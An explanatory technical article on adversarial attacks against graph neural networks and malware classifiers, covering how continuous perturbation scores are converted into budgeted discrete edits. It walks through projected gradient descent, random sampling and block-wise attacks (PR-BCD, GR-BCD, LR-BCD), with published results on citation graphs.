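# Turning continuous adversarial perturbations into discrete edits under a fixed budget

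## The problem: real-valued scores, whole edits and a limit on their number

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually only slightly, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the familiar case, faint noise added to a photograph makes a classifier identify a different object, though people see no difference. Researchers construct such inputs mostly to test models. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the usual method to 2013, when two groups independently thought of defining a loss function for the attacker's goal and following its gradient.

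Small continuous perturbations work well on images, where a pixel can get very slightly brighter. Many other inputs can only change in whole steps. Two accounts in a social network are either linked or not, and an Android app either asks for a permission or doesn't. An attacker can compute how the loss would respond to a hundredth of a link, but can only add a whole one. Attacks on such data therefore tend to have two stages. The attacker first gives every possible change a real-valued perturbation score, and then turns the scores into a short list of changes to make, which is called discretisation.

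An edit is one indivisible change, such as flipping a link, setting a bit or replacing a word. The budget, k, is the largest number of edits the attacker may make (papers also write it as ε, B, δ or Δ). The attack loss rises as the model does worse. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a model that has already been trained. Poisoning attacks change the training data instead, which damages the resulting model. White-box access means that the attacker knows the model completely, including its parameters. Few real attackers have this access, but testers assume it to find out how a system performs in the worst case.

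### The formal problem

Number the possible edits from 1 to n, and let sᵢ = 1 if the attacker makes edit i and sᵢ = 0 otherwise. Writing L(s) for the attack loss after those edits, the attacker's problem is to

maximise L(s) over s ∈ {0,1}ⁿ, subject to s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ ≤ k.

*Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) poses this problem for graphs, with the sign reversed so that the attacker minimises the objective. A graph neural network classifies nodes, such as papers in a citation network, with the help of the links between them. An edit adds a link between two unlinked nodes or deletes an existing link. A graph with N nodes has n = N(N − 1)/2 possible edits, one for each pair of nodes.

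For the loss at each node, they use either cross-entropy or a margin. The margin is the model's probability for the true class minus its highest probability for any other class. This loss stays constant once the model is wrong by a preset amount, so further edits aimed at that node bring no gain. They also treat a harder case in which the defender retrains the model after the edits, and L(s) is then the loss of the retrained model. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) poses the evasion problem in the same way for a newer family of graph models, with a binary matrix of flips and a cap on their number.

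Image attacks usually limit the size of each change, but attacks on binary data need a limit on the number of changes. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) explains that the small neighbourhoods used for images leave no room for reasonable changes to binary data. The smallest possible change to an entry in a vector of zeros and ones is 1, so a per-entry limit below 1 rules out every change, while a limit of 1 allows all the entries to change at once.

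One could try every set of k edits and keep the best. *Projective Ranking-based GNN Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) points out that n possible edits give n choose k such sets. For a graph of 30 nodes, about the size of a modest molecule, n is 435. Three edits give 13.6 million sets, and checking them all at a thousand model evaluations a second would take under four hours. Five edits give about 127 billion sets, which would take four years, and ten give roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ sets. Including the smaller sets, as "at most k" strictly requires, adds only about 1% at k = 5. Scores avoid this search by attaching one number to each edit, so this graph needs only 435 numbers.

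### Where the scores come from

The gradient provides scores with the least computation. Relaxation lets each sᵢ take any value between 0 and 1, so we can compute the slope of L with respect to each sᵢ at the unedited input. A single backward pass through the model gives all n slopes. Raising sᵢ means adding a missing link or removing an existing one, so in both cases a large positive slope marks an edit that looks damaging. Many attacks then take repeated gradient steps and use the final relaxed values as scores.

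Scores can also come from a trained network. Zhang and colleagues give a small network the victim model's internal vectors for two nodes, and it returns a score for linking them. They train it by adding all the fractional links to the graph at once and adjusting the scoring network until the victim model tends to misclassify the result. Unlike a slope at the starting point, such a score reflects the joint effect of many changes, but the training still uses fractional links that no real graph contains.

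A more basic weakness of gradient scores is that they describe the effect of an infinitesimal change, while an edit is a full unit. If g(t) is the slope of the loss when a link's relaxed edit variable equals t, the true effect of the edit is the integral of g(t) from 0 to 1, but the gradient at the unedited input gives only g(0). Suppose the loss changes by 0.4t − 0.6t² as t increases. The slope at the start is +0.4, so the edit looks good for the attacker, but the completed edit lowers the loss by 0.2.

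Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, build an attack on this observation. They average the slope at several points between 0 and 1. Doing this for every pair of nodes would take too much computation, so they do it only for a shortlist chosen using the ordinary gradient. An edit whose starting slope is badly misleading may therefore be left off the shortlist.

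Zhang and colleagues give a starker example using the ReLU function, a common component of these networks, which outputs 0 for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones. They take its slope at 0 as 0, yet moving the input from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1. They saw a similar problem in experiments with a graph attention network on ENZYMES, a collection of small graphs from biochemistry. The gradient was zero at the positions of the missing links, so the gradient attack had no basis for adding any, and accuracy stayed at 65.83% with a budget of three. Random additions with the same budget lowered accuracy to 45.79%, revealing a weakness that testing with this gradient attack alone would have missed.

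Slopes also leave out how edits combine. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) reports pairs of links in a citation graph where flipping either one alone moved the loss in one direction and flipping both moved it in the other. The search was limited to pairs of links that share a node, where interaction is most likely, so it doesn't establish how common the effect is across a whole graph. The paper's attack results also suggest that interactions matter. EvA is a genetic algorithm that searches over whole edits without gradients. When the goal was to change the prediction for a single node, the leading gradient attack did better with a budget of one edit, and EvA did better with two or more.

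### Thresholding and top-k as nearest points

Suppose the attacker now has scores a₁, …, aₙ on a scale from 0 to 1 and needs a binary s. One natural choice is the binary vector closest to the scores, the one that minimises the sum of (sᵢ − aᵢ)². Leaving edit i out contributes aᵢ² to this sum, and making it contributes (1 − aᵢ)². The difference is 1 − 2aᵢ, so

squared distance = (sum of all aᵢ²) + (sum of 1 − 2aᵢ over the edits made).

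The attacker's choices don't affect the first part. The rest depends on which edits enter the second part, and the familiar rules follow from the conditions placed on s.

With no limit on the number of edits, the attacker should use thresholding, which means making every edit for which 1 − 2aᵢ is negative, or equivalently every edit with a score above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the term is zero, and making the edit or leaving it out is equally close to the score. *Verification of Sequential Convex Programming for Parametric Non-convex Optimization* (2025) states the same rule without specifying how to break the tie. In practice a convention settles it, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) defines the standard rule as rounding 0.5 up.

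If s must contain exactly k ones, the attacker minimizes the distance by choosing the k edits with the largest scores, since these have the smallest values of 1 − 2aᵢ. *Learn-Prune-Share for Lifelong Learning* (2020) proves that this top-k selection is optimal with an exchange argument. If a solution includes one edit and omits another with a higher score, swapping the two never increases the distance.

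The attacker's actual constraint is at most k edits, so the vector can contain at most k ones. The allowed vector nearest to the scores has ones at the k highest scores, excluding any that are 0.5 or lower.

If four possible edits have scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and the budget is k = 2, thresholding with 0.5 rounded up makes the first three edits and exceeds the budget. Top-2 selection makes only the first two. The "at most 2" rule makes the same two edits, because both of their scores exceed 0.5. With a budget of 4, top-4 selection has to include the edit with score 0.3, which raises the squared distance from 0.51 to 0.91, while the "at most 4" rule leaves that edit out.

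Another version keeps the k largest entries at their real values and sets the others to zero, which gives the nearest vector with k nonzero entries. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) treats a limit of k changed pixels as a nearest-point problem of this kind, and also restricts each colour value to a permitted range. For a graph, the remaining entries would still have to be turned into whole edits, since an entry of 0.9 isn't a link.

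The source of the scores limits the choice of selection rule. Top-k uses only the order of the scores, so doubling them all doesn't change the selection, but thresholding depends on their scale. Liu and colleagues plot gradients for two example edges that average around 0.004 and 0.007. A threshold of 0.5 would reject both, while top-1 selection would take the second. With raw gradients, the sensible threshold is zero, since a negative gradient predicts that the edit would help the model.

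The nearest vector may not be the most damaging one, because the distance formula does not include the attack loss. Attacks also use principles other than nearness. Some first adjust the relaxed values to fit the budget, or treat them as probabilities and draw the edits at random.

### What makes an edited input valid

An edited input can be invalid in three ways. It may be of the wrong type, like a graph with a link of strength 0.7 when the data allow only 0 and 1. It may exceed the budget, as the thresholded example did. Or it may break a rule of its domain.

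An undirected link occupies two entries in a graph's adjacency matrix, one for each direction, so Liu and colleagues allow 2Δ changed entries for a budget of Δ links. A tester who allows only Δ changed entries accidentally halves the attacker's budget.

Domain rules vary far more than type and budget constraints. Akhondzadeh and colleagues consider one that limits how much any node's number of links may grow, for instance by half. Under that limit, a node with two neighbours can gain only one more. If the two highest scores both belong to new links at that node, top-2 selection produces a graph that is binary and within budget but breaks the rule. In malware testing, the feature vector records what an app contains, and an attack on the vector means little unless someone can build a working app that matches it. NIST describes a similar problem in network security, where methods borrowed from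 continuous data produced infeasible examples. Thresholding guarantees only the correct type, and top-k selection also guarantees the budget, so domain rules need a separate check.

### Why a weak discretisation step matters to defenders

Testers usually report robustness as the model's accuracy under attack or as the share of attacks that fail. Both figures depend on how strong the attack was. If the scores pointed to damaging changes but the discretisation step lost their effect, the model looks more robust than it is. A failed attack can't show that no successful one exists. Showing that requires a certificate, which bounds the worst case over every permitted set of edits, and most published robustness figures are not certified. NIST describes a long series of defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones, including 13 that a single team circumvented.

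To isolate the effect of rounding, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran one continuous attack against PAD-SMA, a malware detector with built-in defences, and changed only how they converted the output to zeros and ones. The attack succeeded on 36.82% of malicious apps with their own rounding method, but on only 8.25% with the better of two standard methods. A tester who used only the standard methods would have concluded that the detector resisted more than nine in ten attacks.

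The comparison in *EvA* is larger in scale but harder to interpret. On CoraML, a citation graph, with a budget of 15% of the links attached to the target nodes, the leading gradient attack reduced a standard graph network's accuracy to 52.67%, while EvA reduced it to 37.65%. Some of that fifteen-point gap surely comes from working with whole edits throughout, but EvA also optimises accuracy itself, whereas a gradient attack needs a smooth substitute. The choice of objective matters a great deal. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues changed only the objective of an older genetic search to accuracy, the model's accuracy under attack dropped from 75.08% to 44.41%.

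## Flipping edges by projected gradient descent and random sampling

Many later graph attacks build on a method that Xu and colleagues developed in 2019. It relaxes each edge flip to a value between 0 and 1, then raises the attack loss in small gradient steps, projecting the values back within the budget after each step. At the end, it treats the values as probabilities and randomly samples which edges to flip. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) credits Xu and colleagues with the relaxation. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023) chose the attack for their main tests in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* because it is the strongest in most settings.

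### A graph that accepts fractional links

The adjacency matrix A of a graph with N nodes is an N × N table in which Aᵢⱼ = 1 if nodes i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. The model under attack is a graph convolutional network (GCN), one of the simplest graph neural networks. Each layer replaces a node's features with a weighted sum of its own features and its neighbours', multiplies the result by learned weights, and sets negative values to zero. If nodes i and j have dᵢ and dⱼ neighbours, their link has weight 1/√((dᵢ + 1)(dⱼ + 1)) in that sum. Adding a link therefore lowers the weight of every other link at the same two nodes, which is one reason the effect of one edit depends on the others.

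This arithmetic does not require the entries of A to be 0 or 1. A GCN can also compute an output for a link of strength 0.3, which makes the relaxation possible.

Xu and colleagues describe the edits with a second symmetric table S, in which Sᵢⱼ = 1 means that the attacker flips that pair. The edited graph is

A′ = A + C ∘ S,

where ∘ multiplies two tables entry by entry. C holds +1 wherever a link is missing, −1 wherever one exists, and 0 on the diagonal, so no node can gain a link to itself. Suppose nodes 1 and 2 have a link and nodes 1 and 3 don't. Setting S₁₂ = S₁₃ = 1 deletes the existing link and adds the missing one. Setting both to 0.3 weakens the existing link to 0.7 and creates a new one of strength 0.3. The vector s of the formal problem lists the entries of S above the diagonal.

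C also makes a positive slope favour the attacker for both deletions and additions. By the chain rule, the slope for an edit is the slope for the link's strength multiplied by the link's entry in C. That entry is −1 for existing links, which reverses the slope's sign.

### The gradient loop

The relaxed problem is to maximise L(s) with every sᵢ between 0 and 1 and a total of at most k. Each round of the attack takes a gradient step and then corrects it:

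a = s + η∇L(s), then s = the allowed vector nearest to a.

Here η is the step size, and the correction is the budget projection. The method is usually called projected gradient descent (PGD), a name that fits the version with the sign reversed, where the attacker minimises. Xu and colleagues ran 200 rounds with η = 200/√t in round t. Such long steps suit very small slopes. A slope of 0.005 moves an entry by 1 in the first round and by about 0.07 in the last.

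Repeating the gradient step partly fixes the weakness of scoring edits with a single gradient. After the first round, the attack measures slopes on a partly edited graph, so each slope reflects the other partial edits, and an entry can decrease again if its slope changes sign. For the earlier edit that changes the loss by 0.4t − 0.6t², the slope reaches zero at t = 1/3, so with small enough steps the loop settles there instead of continuing to 1.

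Rounding inside the loop would undo this progress. *Attack by Unlearning* (2026) explains that an entry rising from 0 to 0.2 would round back to 0, so small gains could never build up. The paper attributes this fault to standard PGD, but the attack of Xu and colleagues doesn't have it. Their projection returns fractional values, which they convert to whole edits only after the last round.

### Deriving the budget projection

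The projection minimises ½Σ(sᵢ − aᵢ)² over the allowed vectors. Xu and colleagues solve this with a Lagrangian, which moves the budget into the objective by charging a price μ ≥ 0 for each unit of it:

½Σ(sᵢ − aᵢ)² + μ(Σsᵢ − k), with every sᵢ between 0 and 1.

For a given μ, the entries no longer affect one another, and we can minimise each separately. The derivative with respect to sᵢ is sᵢ − aᵢ + μ, which is zero at sᵢ = aᵢ − μ. If that value lies outside the range from 0 to 1, the nearer end of the range is best, because the expression is a parabola in sᵢ. So

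sᵢ = clip(aᵢ − μ),

where clip turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1. Every entry has the same μ subtracted from it.

The optimality conditions also require μ(Σsᵢ − k) = 0, so μ is zero unless the total equals the budget k. If clipping alone brings the total to k or less, μ = 0 and the projection is complete. Otherwise, μ is the positive number that makes the clipped entries add up to k.

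μ has no simple formula, because its value determines which entries reach 0 or 1. But the total never rises as μ grows, so the attacker can find μ by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval. The initial interval runs from μ = min(a) − 1, where every entry clips to 1 and the total is n, to μ = max(a), where every entry clips to 0. The attacker tries the midpoint, keeps the upper half if the total is above k and the lower half if it is below, and repeats. Reaching a tolerance of ξ takes about log₂(interval width/ξ) halvings.

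For the four scores used earlier, 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, with k = 2, the interval runs from −0.7 to 0.9. The first five midpoints are 0.1, −0.3, −0.1, 0 and 0.05, which give totals of 1.9, 3.3, 2.7, 2.3 and 2.1. The sixth, μ = 0.075, gives exactly 2. The projected values are 0.825, 0.525, 0.425 and 0.225. No entry needs clipping, so the projection subtracts an equal share of the 0.3 excess from each score. With a budget of 1, μ would be 1/3, the lowest score would clip to 0, and the others would become about 0.567, 0.267 and 0.167.

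### What projection does to the ranking

Subtracting the same number from every entry and clipping can't move a lower score above a higher one. Clipping can create ties at 0 or 1, but when the total equals a whole-number budget k, these ties don't affect top-k selection. No entry exceeds 1, so at least k entries must be above 0, and at most k can equal 1. In the example, top-2 selection picks the first two edits both before and after the projection. An attacker who finishes with top-k therefore doesn't need one last projection.

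Projection inside the loop matters because the attack computes the next gradient at the projected point. Once the values sum to the budget, an entry between 0 and 1 can rise only if its gradient step is larger than μ, so edits with weaker gradients shrink towards zero. Without projection, the attack could compute gradients on a graph with far more fractional change than k edits could produce.

*On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) combines the two rules, using this projection in the loop and making the edits with the largest entries at the end. With 1,000 edits, the attack lowered a GCN's accuracy on the Cora citation graph from 80.06% to 77.88%, while random edits lowered it to 78.30%. The attack maximises the change in the model's internal vectors and ignores the class labels, so its small effect isn't good evidence against top-k.

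### Drawing whole edits

Xu and colleagues prefer to sample. They treat each final value as the probability of making that edit and decide every edit independently (Bernoulli sampling). The expected number of edits is the sum of the probabilities, which the projection keeps within k, but an individual draw may exceed k. For the projected values in the example, the number of edits varies as follows.

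| Edits in one draw | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 25.4% |
| 2 | 42.3% |
| 3 | 24.5% |
| 4 | 4.1% |

A draw exceeds the budget of two 28.6% of the time, uses exactly two edits 42.3% of the time, and uses fewer 29.1% of the time. The stated algorithm therefore makes several draws, rejects those over budget, and keeps the remaining one with the strongest attack loss. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues made 20 draws and instead chose the graph with the highest misclassification rate.

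Twenty draws are almost certain to include at least one within budget. When the probabilities add up to a whole number k, the median number of edits is also k, so a draw goes over budget at most half the time. The chance that all 20 go over budget is then below one in a million.

Wasted budget is a more serious problem. In the example, draws within budget use an average of only 1.54 of the two allowed edits. With a budget of 270 spread over thousands of small probabilities, the number of edits drawn has a standard deviation of about 16, and a typical accepted draw falls about 13 edits short, or 5% of the budget. The shortfall nearly disappears if the loop has pushed most values close to 0 or 1.

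A draw may also fall short of the edit budget because the loop stopped too early. In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024) used the same projection and sampling to change which links an explanation method marks as important, without changing the model's prediction. They allowed up to 15 edits on most of their synthetic graphs and as many as 2,000 draws, but the attacks made only about three to seven edits on average. These attacks ran for 100 rounds, and running more rounds increased the number of edits. On one dataset, going from 100 to 300 rounds increased the drop in explanation accuracy from 0.269 to 0.364.

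Despite these drawbacks, sampling lets the attacker test candidates on real graphs. For the edit that settled at 1/3, the relaxed loss is about +0.067. But a draw makes the edit a third of the time, for a loss of −0.2, and otherwise leaves the graph unchanged, so the average loss over draws is about −0.067. The relaxed loss therefore has the wrong sign. Since the attacker computes the true loss of each draw, it will keep one that leaves this edit out, whereas top-1 selection would make the edit without checking its true loss.

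Twenty draws cover the good candidates better in small problems than in large ones. In the four-score example, one draw has a 19.3% chance of picking exactly the top two edits, so 20 draws include that pair 98.6% of the time. With hundreds of uncertain edits, the chance of drawing exactly the top k is negligible, although an attacker can add that set to the candidates with one more evaluation. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) changed the final step in another way, collecting 100 draws that all satisfied the budget and keeping the strongest.

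### Results on Cora and Citeseer

Xu and colleagues tested the attack on two citation graphs, in which nodes are papers and the model predicts each paper's subject. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* lists 2,708 papers and 5,429 links for Cora, and *Edge Dithering for Robust Adaptive Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) lists 3,327 papers for Citeseer. They trained the GCN on 140 labelled papers from Cora or 120 from Citeseer, tested it on 1,000 others, and averaged the results over five splits.

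The attacker had white-box access and a budget equal to 5% of the number of existing edges. On Cora, that is about 270 edits out of nearly 3.7 million possible ones.

They compared PGD with three other attacks. DICE deletes links within classes and adds links between classes. Meta-Self treats the graph as a setting of the training process and follows the meta-gradient, which is the gradient of the loss through training. The greedy attack is a version of Meta-Self that leaves the model's weights fixed, so it is the fairest comparison for PGD. The table gives the percentage of test papers that the fixed model misclassified.

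| Attack on the fixed model | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 28.9 |
| DICE | 18.9 | 29.8 |
| Meta-Self | 22.7 | 31.2 |
| Greedy | 25.2 | 34.6 |
| PGD, cross-entropy loss | 28.0 | 36.0 |
| PGD, margin loss | 27.8 | 37.1 |

On Cora, PGD with cross-entropy caused 98 additional errors per 1,000 test papers, compared with 70 for the greedy attack. On Citeseer, PGD with the margin loss caused 82, compared with 57 for the greedy attack. The standard deviations across splits were at most half a percentage point, so these differences are unlikely to be noise. The choice of loss mattered much less, and neither loss was better on both graphs.

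It's less clear which part of the method produced the improvement. PGD adjusts all the edits together and can reverse a bad start, while a greedy attack keeps each edit once it's made. Xu and colleagues also chose PGD's final graph from up to 20 candidates by misclassification rate, the same measure the table reports. They didn't try top-k on the same relaxed values, or give the greedy attack a similar choice of candidates. They also didn't report the loss before and after sampling, which would have shown the discretisation gap. Their plots only show the loss on fractional graphs converging during the gradient loop. The results support the full method over a greedy attack, but don't show whether random sampling was a good way to produce the final graph.

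### When the defender retrains

Xu and colleagues also built a min-max version of the attack for a defender who retrains after the edits. It alternates between updating the model's weights to resist the current edits and updating the edits by PGD, then samples discrete edits as before. Against the original fixed model, this version was weaker than plain PGD, with misclassification rates of 26.0% to 26.4% on Cora.

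Against the retrained model, it reached 30.8% on Cora with cross-entropy, compared with 29.6% for Meta-Self. On Citeseer, its best result was 39.6%, compared with 39.7% for Meta-Self. Xu and colleagues warn that the alternating procedure may leave the retrained model with poor weights, which would themselves cause errors, so even the small advantage on Cora is doubtful.

Mujkanovic and colleagues later reported that the min-max version is weaker than taking the edits found against a fixed model and training a new model on them. They kept the relaxation, projection and sampling, but replaced the alternating updates with gradients through the whole training run. This attack, Meta-PGD, often beat the greedy meta-gradient attack. They found that starting with every edit at zero could cause convergence problems, and sometimes started from the edits of an earlier attack instead.

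A defender can use the same loop to train a more resistant model. Xu and colleagues alternated between PGD steps on the graph and updates to the model's weights, using the fractional graphs without sampling. On Cora, this lowered misclassification under a 5% attack from 28.0% to 22.0%, with almost no change on the unedited graph. Little of this protection remained under a 10% attack, where the model trained against 5% misclassified 32.1% of test papers, compared with 32.7% for an ordinary model. Mujkanovic and colleagues attribute gains like these to additional techniques, such as training on the model's own predicted labels, and consider adversarial training against link edits unsolved.

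### The attack's later record and its limit

For a fixed model, the basic attack still works well. Mujkanovic and colleagues adapted attacks to each of seven defences, and PGD usually lowered accuracy over the whole test set the most. Their version included the changed sampling and starting values, and improved losses. Hou and colleagues followed their procedure on Cora ML, another version of the citation graph. With a 5% budget, the attack reduced an undefended GCN's accuracy from 85.0% to 75.3%, a drop of 9.7 points, close to the 9.8 in the original Cora experiment. With a 20% budget, accuracy fell to 60.9%, below the 65.0% of a network that ignores the links.

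Memory is the main practical limit. The attack stores a relaxed value and a gradient for every pair of nodes, which is manageable for Cora's 3.7 million pairs. Hou and colleagues couldn't run it on ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph with about 170,000 papers and over 14 billion pairs. Storing one 32-bit number for each pair would take about 58 gigabytes.

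## Large graphs and limits on each node: block-wise attacks

A GCN only needs to store the links that exist, about 1.2 million of them in ogbn-arxiv. PGD also needs a value for every missing link, because it gets no gradient for a link that it leaves out of the computation. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues estimated that running PGD on ogbn-arxiv would take about a terabyte of GPU memory. For Products, a network of 2.4 million items sold on Amazon, the full adjacency matrix alone would take 24 terabytes.

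Projected Randomized Block Coordinate Descent (PR-BCD) optimises one random block of possible edits at a time. It needed 4.3 gigabytes of memory on ogbn-arxiv. Later attacks have kept this scheme but changed which edits are valid.

### Searching in random blocks

PR-BCD starts by drawing a random block of b node pairs, with b larger than the budget, and gives each pair a relaxed value just above zero. Each round takes a gradient step on these b values and applies the budget projection, as PGD does. The attack then discards every pair whose value has fallen to zero. If more than half of the pairs remain, it also discards those with the lowest values. It refills the block with new random pairs, so that at least half of the block is new in every round.

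After a set number of rounds, the attack stops drawing new pairs and refines the last block with shrinking steps. It then takes the values from the round with the highest relaxed loss and converts them into discrete edits. The main experiments used 400 rounds with new pairs, followed by 100 rounds of refinement.

A new pair stays in the block only if its first gradient step is larger than μ, the amount the projection subtracts from every value. An edit that does damage only in combination with others can therefore drop out before the others enter the block.

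Most possible edits in a large graph never enter a block. For ogbn-arxiv, the block size b was 10 million, or 0.07% of the pairs. Replacing between half and all of the block 400 times would reach only about 13% to 24% of the pairs. On small graphs, sampling did not weaken the attack. With a budget of 10% of the links, PR-BCD reduced a GCN's accuracy to 64.5% on Cora ML and 56.8% on Citeseer, compared with 66.2% and 59.4% for PGD over all the pairs. Geisler and colleagues found that block size matters more on larger graphs, though running more rounds can make up for a smaller block.

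### One top-k candidate, then random draws

For the final step, Geisler and colleagues used Xu and colleagues' rejection sampling with one change. The first candidate is the top-k set, which contains the k edits with the highest relaxed values. The other candidates are Bernoulli samples, and the attack rejects those with more than k edits. It then keeps the candidate with the highest loss on the discrete graph. In a tie it keeps the earlier candidate, so a sample replaces the top-k set only if its loss is higher.

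They made the change partly because the top-k set always fits the budget, so the attack always ends with a solution. The other reason was "improved attack strength (at the cost of a potential bias)".

The top-k set is probably included mainly because it strengthens the attack, since twenty random draws almost never all exceed the budget. It avoids the budget that random draws waste, and in a large problem those draws would almost never produce the same set. It introduces bias because it is chosen by ranking the edits individually rather than drawn at random from the optimised probabilities.

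The random draws still guard against a misleading ranking, as in the earlier example, where an edit's relaxed value settled at 1/3 even though completing the edit lowers the loss. Geisler and colleagues also recommend monitoring the relaxation error, which would reveal such cases. Their published comparisons test whole attacks, so they don't show how much the top-k candidate adds.

### Greedy flips on a schedule

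The same paper offers a greedy alternative, GR-BCD, which flips whole links and so leaves no fractional ones to convert. Each round, it draws a new random block of node pairs, computes their gradients on the current graph, and flips the links with the largest gradients. A schedule divides the budget over the rounds. In the experiments the split is even, so a budget of 5,000 edits over 500 rounds allows ten flips per round. The block only has to be as large as the number of flips in one round, and there is no step size to tune.

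The drawback is that GR-BCD rarely reverses a flip, because it would have to draw the same pair again and the gradient for reversing the flip would have to be among the largest in the new block. PR-BCD can lower a pair's value gradually, in any round when the pair is in its block.

The two attacks also need different losses. An attack can keep raising cross-entropy by targeting nodes that the model already misclassifies, which wastes budget when the goal is to lower accuracy. Masked cross-entropy counts only the correctly classified nodes. On Citeseer with a 10% budget, switching to it lowered a GCN's accuracy under a greedy attack from 64.8% to 57.4%, but under PGD only from 64.3% to 64.1%.

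Geisler and colleagues partly attribute PGD's problem to the projection. Once a node is misclassified, the edits that caused it get no more gradient from the masked loss, but the projection keeps subtracting μ from their values. The edits weaken until the model classifies the node correctly again, and the cycle repeats. A loss based on the hyperbolic tangent of the margin avoids this because it still provides a gradient when a node is somewhat past the point of misclassification. With that loss, PGD reduced accuracy to 59.4%. The comparisons below therefore use masked cross-entropy for GR-BCD and the tanh margin for PR-BCD.

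The table gives accuracy (%) on Cora ML under attacks that had direct access to the model being tested. GDC is a GCN that first spreads links over a wider neighbourhood. Soft Median is GDC with a defence that gives less weight to neighbours far from the median. Without an attack, all three models scored between 82% and 84%.

| Model and attack | 1% of links | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
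| GCN, GR-BCD | 78.9 | 69.9 | 61.9 | 47.5 | 33.3 | 14.8 |
| GCN, PR-BCD | 79.2 | 70.4 | 63.5 | 47.8 | 30.9 | 14.1 |
| GDC, GR-BCD | 80.8 | 74.9 | 70.3 | 62.3 | 51.3 | 39.6 |
| GDC, PR-BCD | 79.9 | 71.1 | 64.5 | 53.2 | 45.7 | 40.0 |
| Soft Median, GR-BCD | 80.7 | 77.3 | 74.9 | 69.2 | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| Soft Median, PR-BCD | 79.6 | 73.5 | 69.0 | 61.5 | 56.4 | 52.3 |

Against the plain GCN, the greedy attack (GR-BCD) was slightly stronger than PR-BCD at budgets up to 25%. Geisler and colleagues conclude that a GCN's gradients on the unedited graph are an excellent guide to the effect of a flip. The other two models did not follow this pattern. A tester who used only GR-BCD would report that Soft Median keeps 74.9% accuracy under a 10% attack, but PR-BCD can reduce it to 69.0%.

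The greedy attack, GR-BCD, also lost its lead over PR-BCD on the largest graphs, even against a GCN. With a 10% budget, GR-BCD lowered accuracy further on PubMed, a citation graph of 19,717 papers, to 59.2% compared with 62.0% for PR-BCD. PR-BCD was stronger on ogbn-arxiv, where it lowered accuracy to 23.5% compared with 29.2% for GR-BCD, and on Products, where the figures were 46.5% and 53.8%. Size may not be the cause, since the models for these two graphs also had more layers.

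### A separate limit for each node

A single budget for the whole graph lets an attacker concentrate edits on a few nodes. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, point out that a 5% budget allows 798 edits on Cora ML, where most nodes have fewer than three neighbours. When they ran PR-BCD, many of the nodes it successfully attacked had received more edits than they originally had links. That much rewiring may also change a node's correct label, in which case the model's new prediction isn't clearly an error.

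Their attack, LR-BCD, adds a limit for each node to the overall budget. On most graphs they set it to half the node's number of links, rounded down. A node with two or three neighbours can therefore take part in only one edit, and a node with one neighbour cannot take part in any. Every edit counts against the limits of both nodes involved, so the attack cannot add a link to a node with one neighbour even if the other node has edits left.

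The simple projection can't handle these limits, because it used a single multiplier μ to enforce one budget. Now each node has its own constraint, and finding the nearest allowed point becomes a hard problem. Gosch and colleagues use a greedy procedure instead. It clips the relaxed values to the range from 0 to 1 and goes through them from highest to lowest. If a value fits within what remains of the overall budget and of the limits at both nodes, the procedure keeps it in full and subtracts it from all three. Otherwise it leaves that edit out.

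Suppose the four scores used earlier belong to edits between five nodes, with an overall budget of two edits and a limit of one edit per node.

| Edit | Score | Value after greedy projection | Final edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.9 | 0.9 | yes |
| A–C | 0.6 | 0 | no |
| B–D | 0.5 | 0 | no |
| D–E | 0.3 | 0.3 | yes |

After A–B, nodes A and B each have only 0.1 left, so neither A–C nor B–D fits, but D–E does. For the final step, LR-BCD repeats the procedure but counts every edit as a full unit. Because all the limits are whole numbers, the result is always binary and valid. Ordinary top-2 selection would have picked A–B and A–C, which exceeds A's limit.

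The greedy order can miss the best combination. If A–C and B–D both had scores of 0.8 and D–E weren't available, the procedure would still take A–B first and then have to stop, with a total score of 0.9. A–C and B–D are compatible and would total 1.6.

Random sampling would often violate these limits. If a node allows one edit and has many small relaxed values adding up to 1, sampling each edit independently selects two or more about 26% of the time. With twenty such nodes that share no candidate edits, only about 0.2% of draws would satisfy every limit. LR-BCD's deterministic final step avoids wasting draws this way, but it produces only one candidate, so the attack has no alternatives to compare on the discrete graph.

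Gosch and colleagues compared the two attacks on test nodes held out from training. With a 5% budget, the limits made almost no difference for a GCN on Cora ML, where accuracy was 66.0% under LR-BCD and 66.2% under PR-BCD. With larger budgets, the limits weakened the attack. The table gives accuracy with a 25% budget for a GCN and for a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

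| Graph | GCN, PR-BCD | GCN, LR-BCD | GAT, PR-BCD | GAT, LR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 44.1 | 47.9 | 43.5 | 36.2 |
| Cora ML | 38.0 | 48.5 | 33.1 | 27.1 |
| Citeseer | 38.0 | 45.3 | 35.7 | 29.4 |

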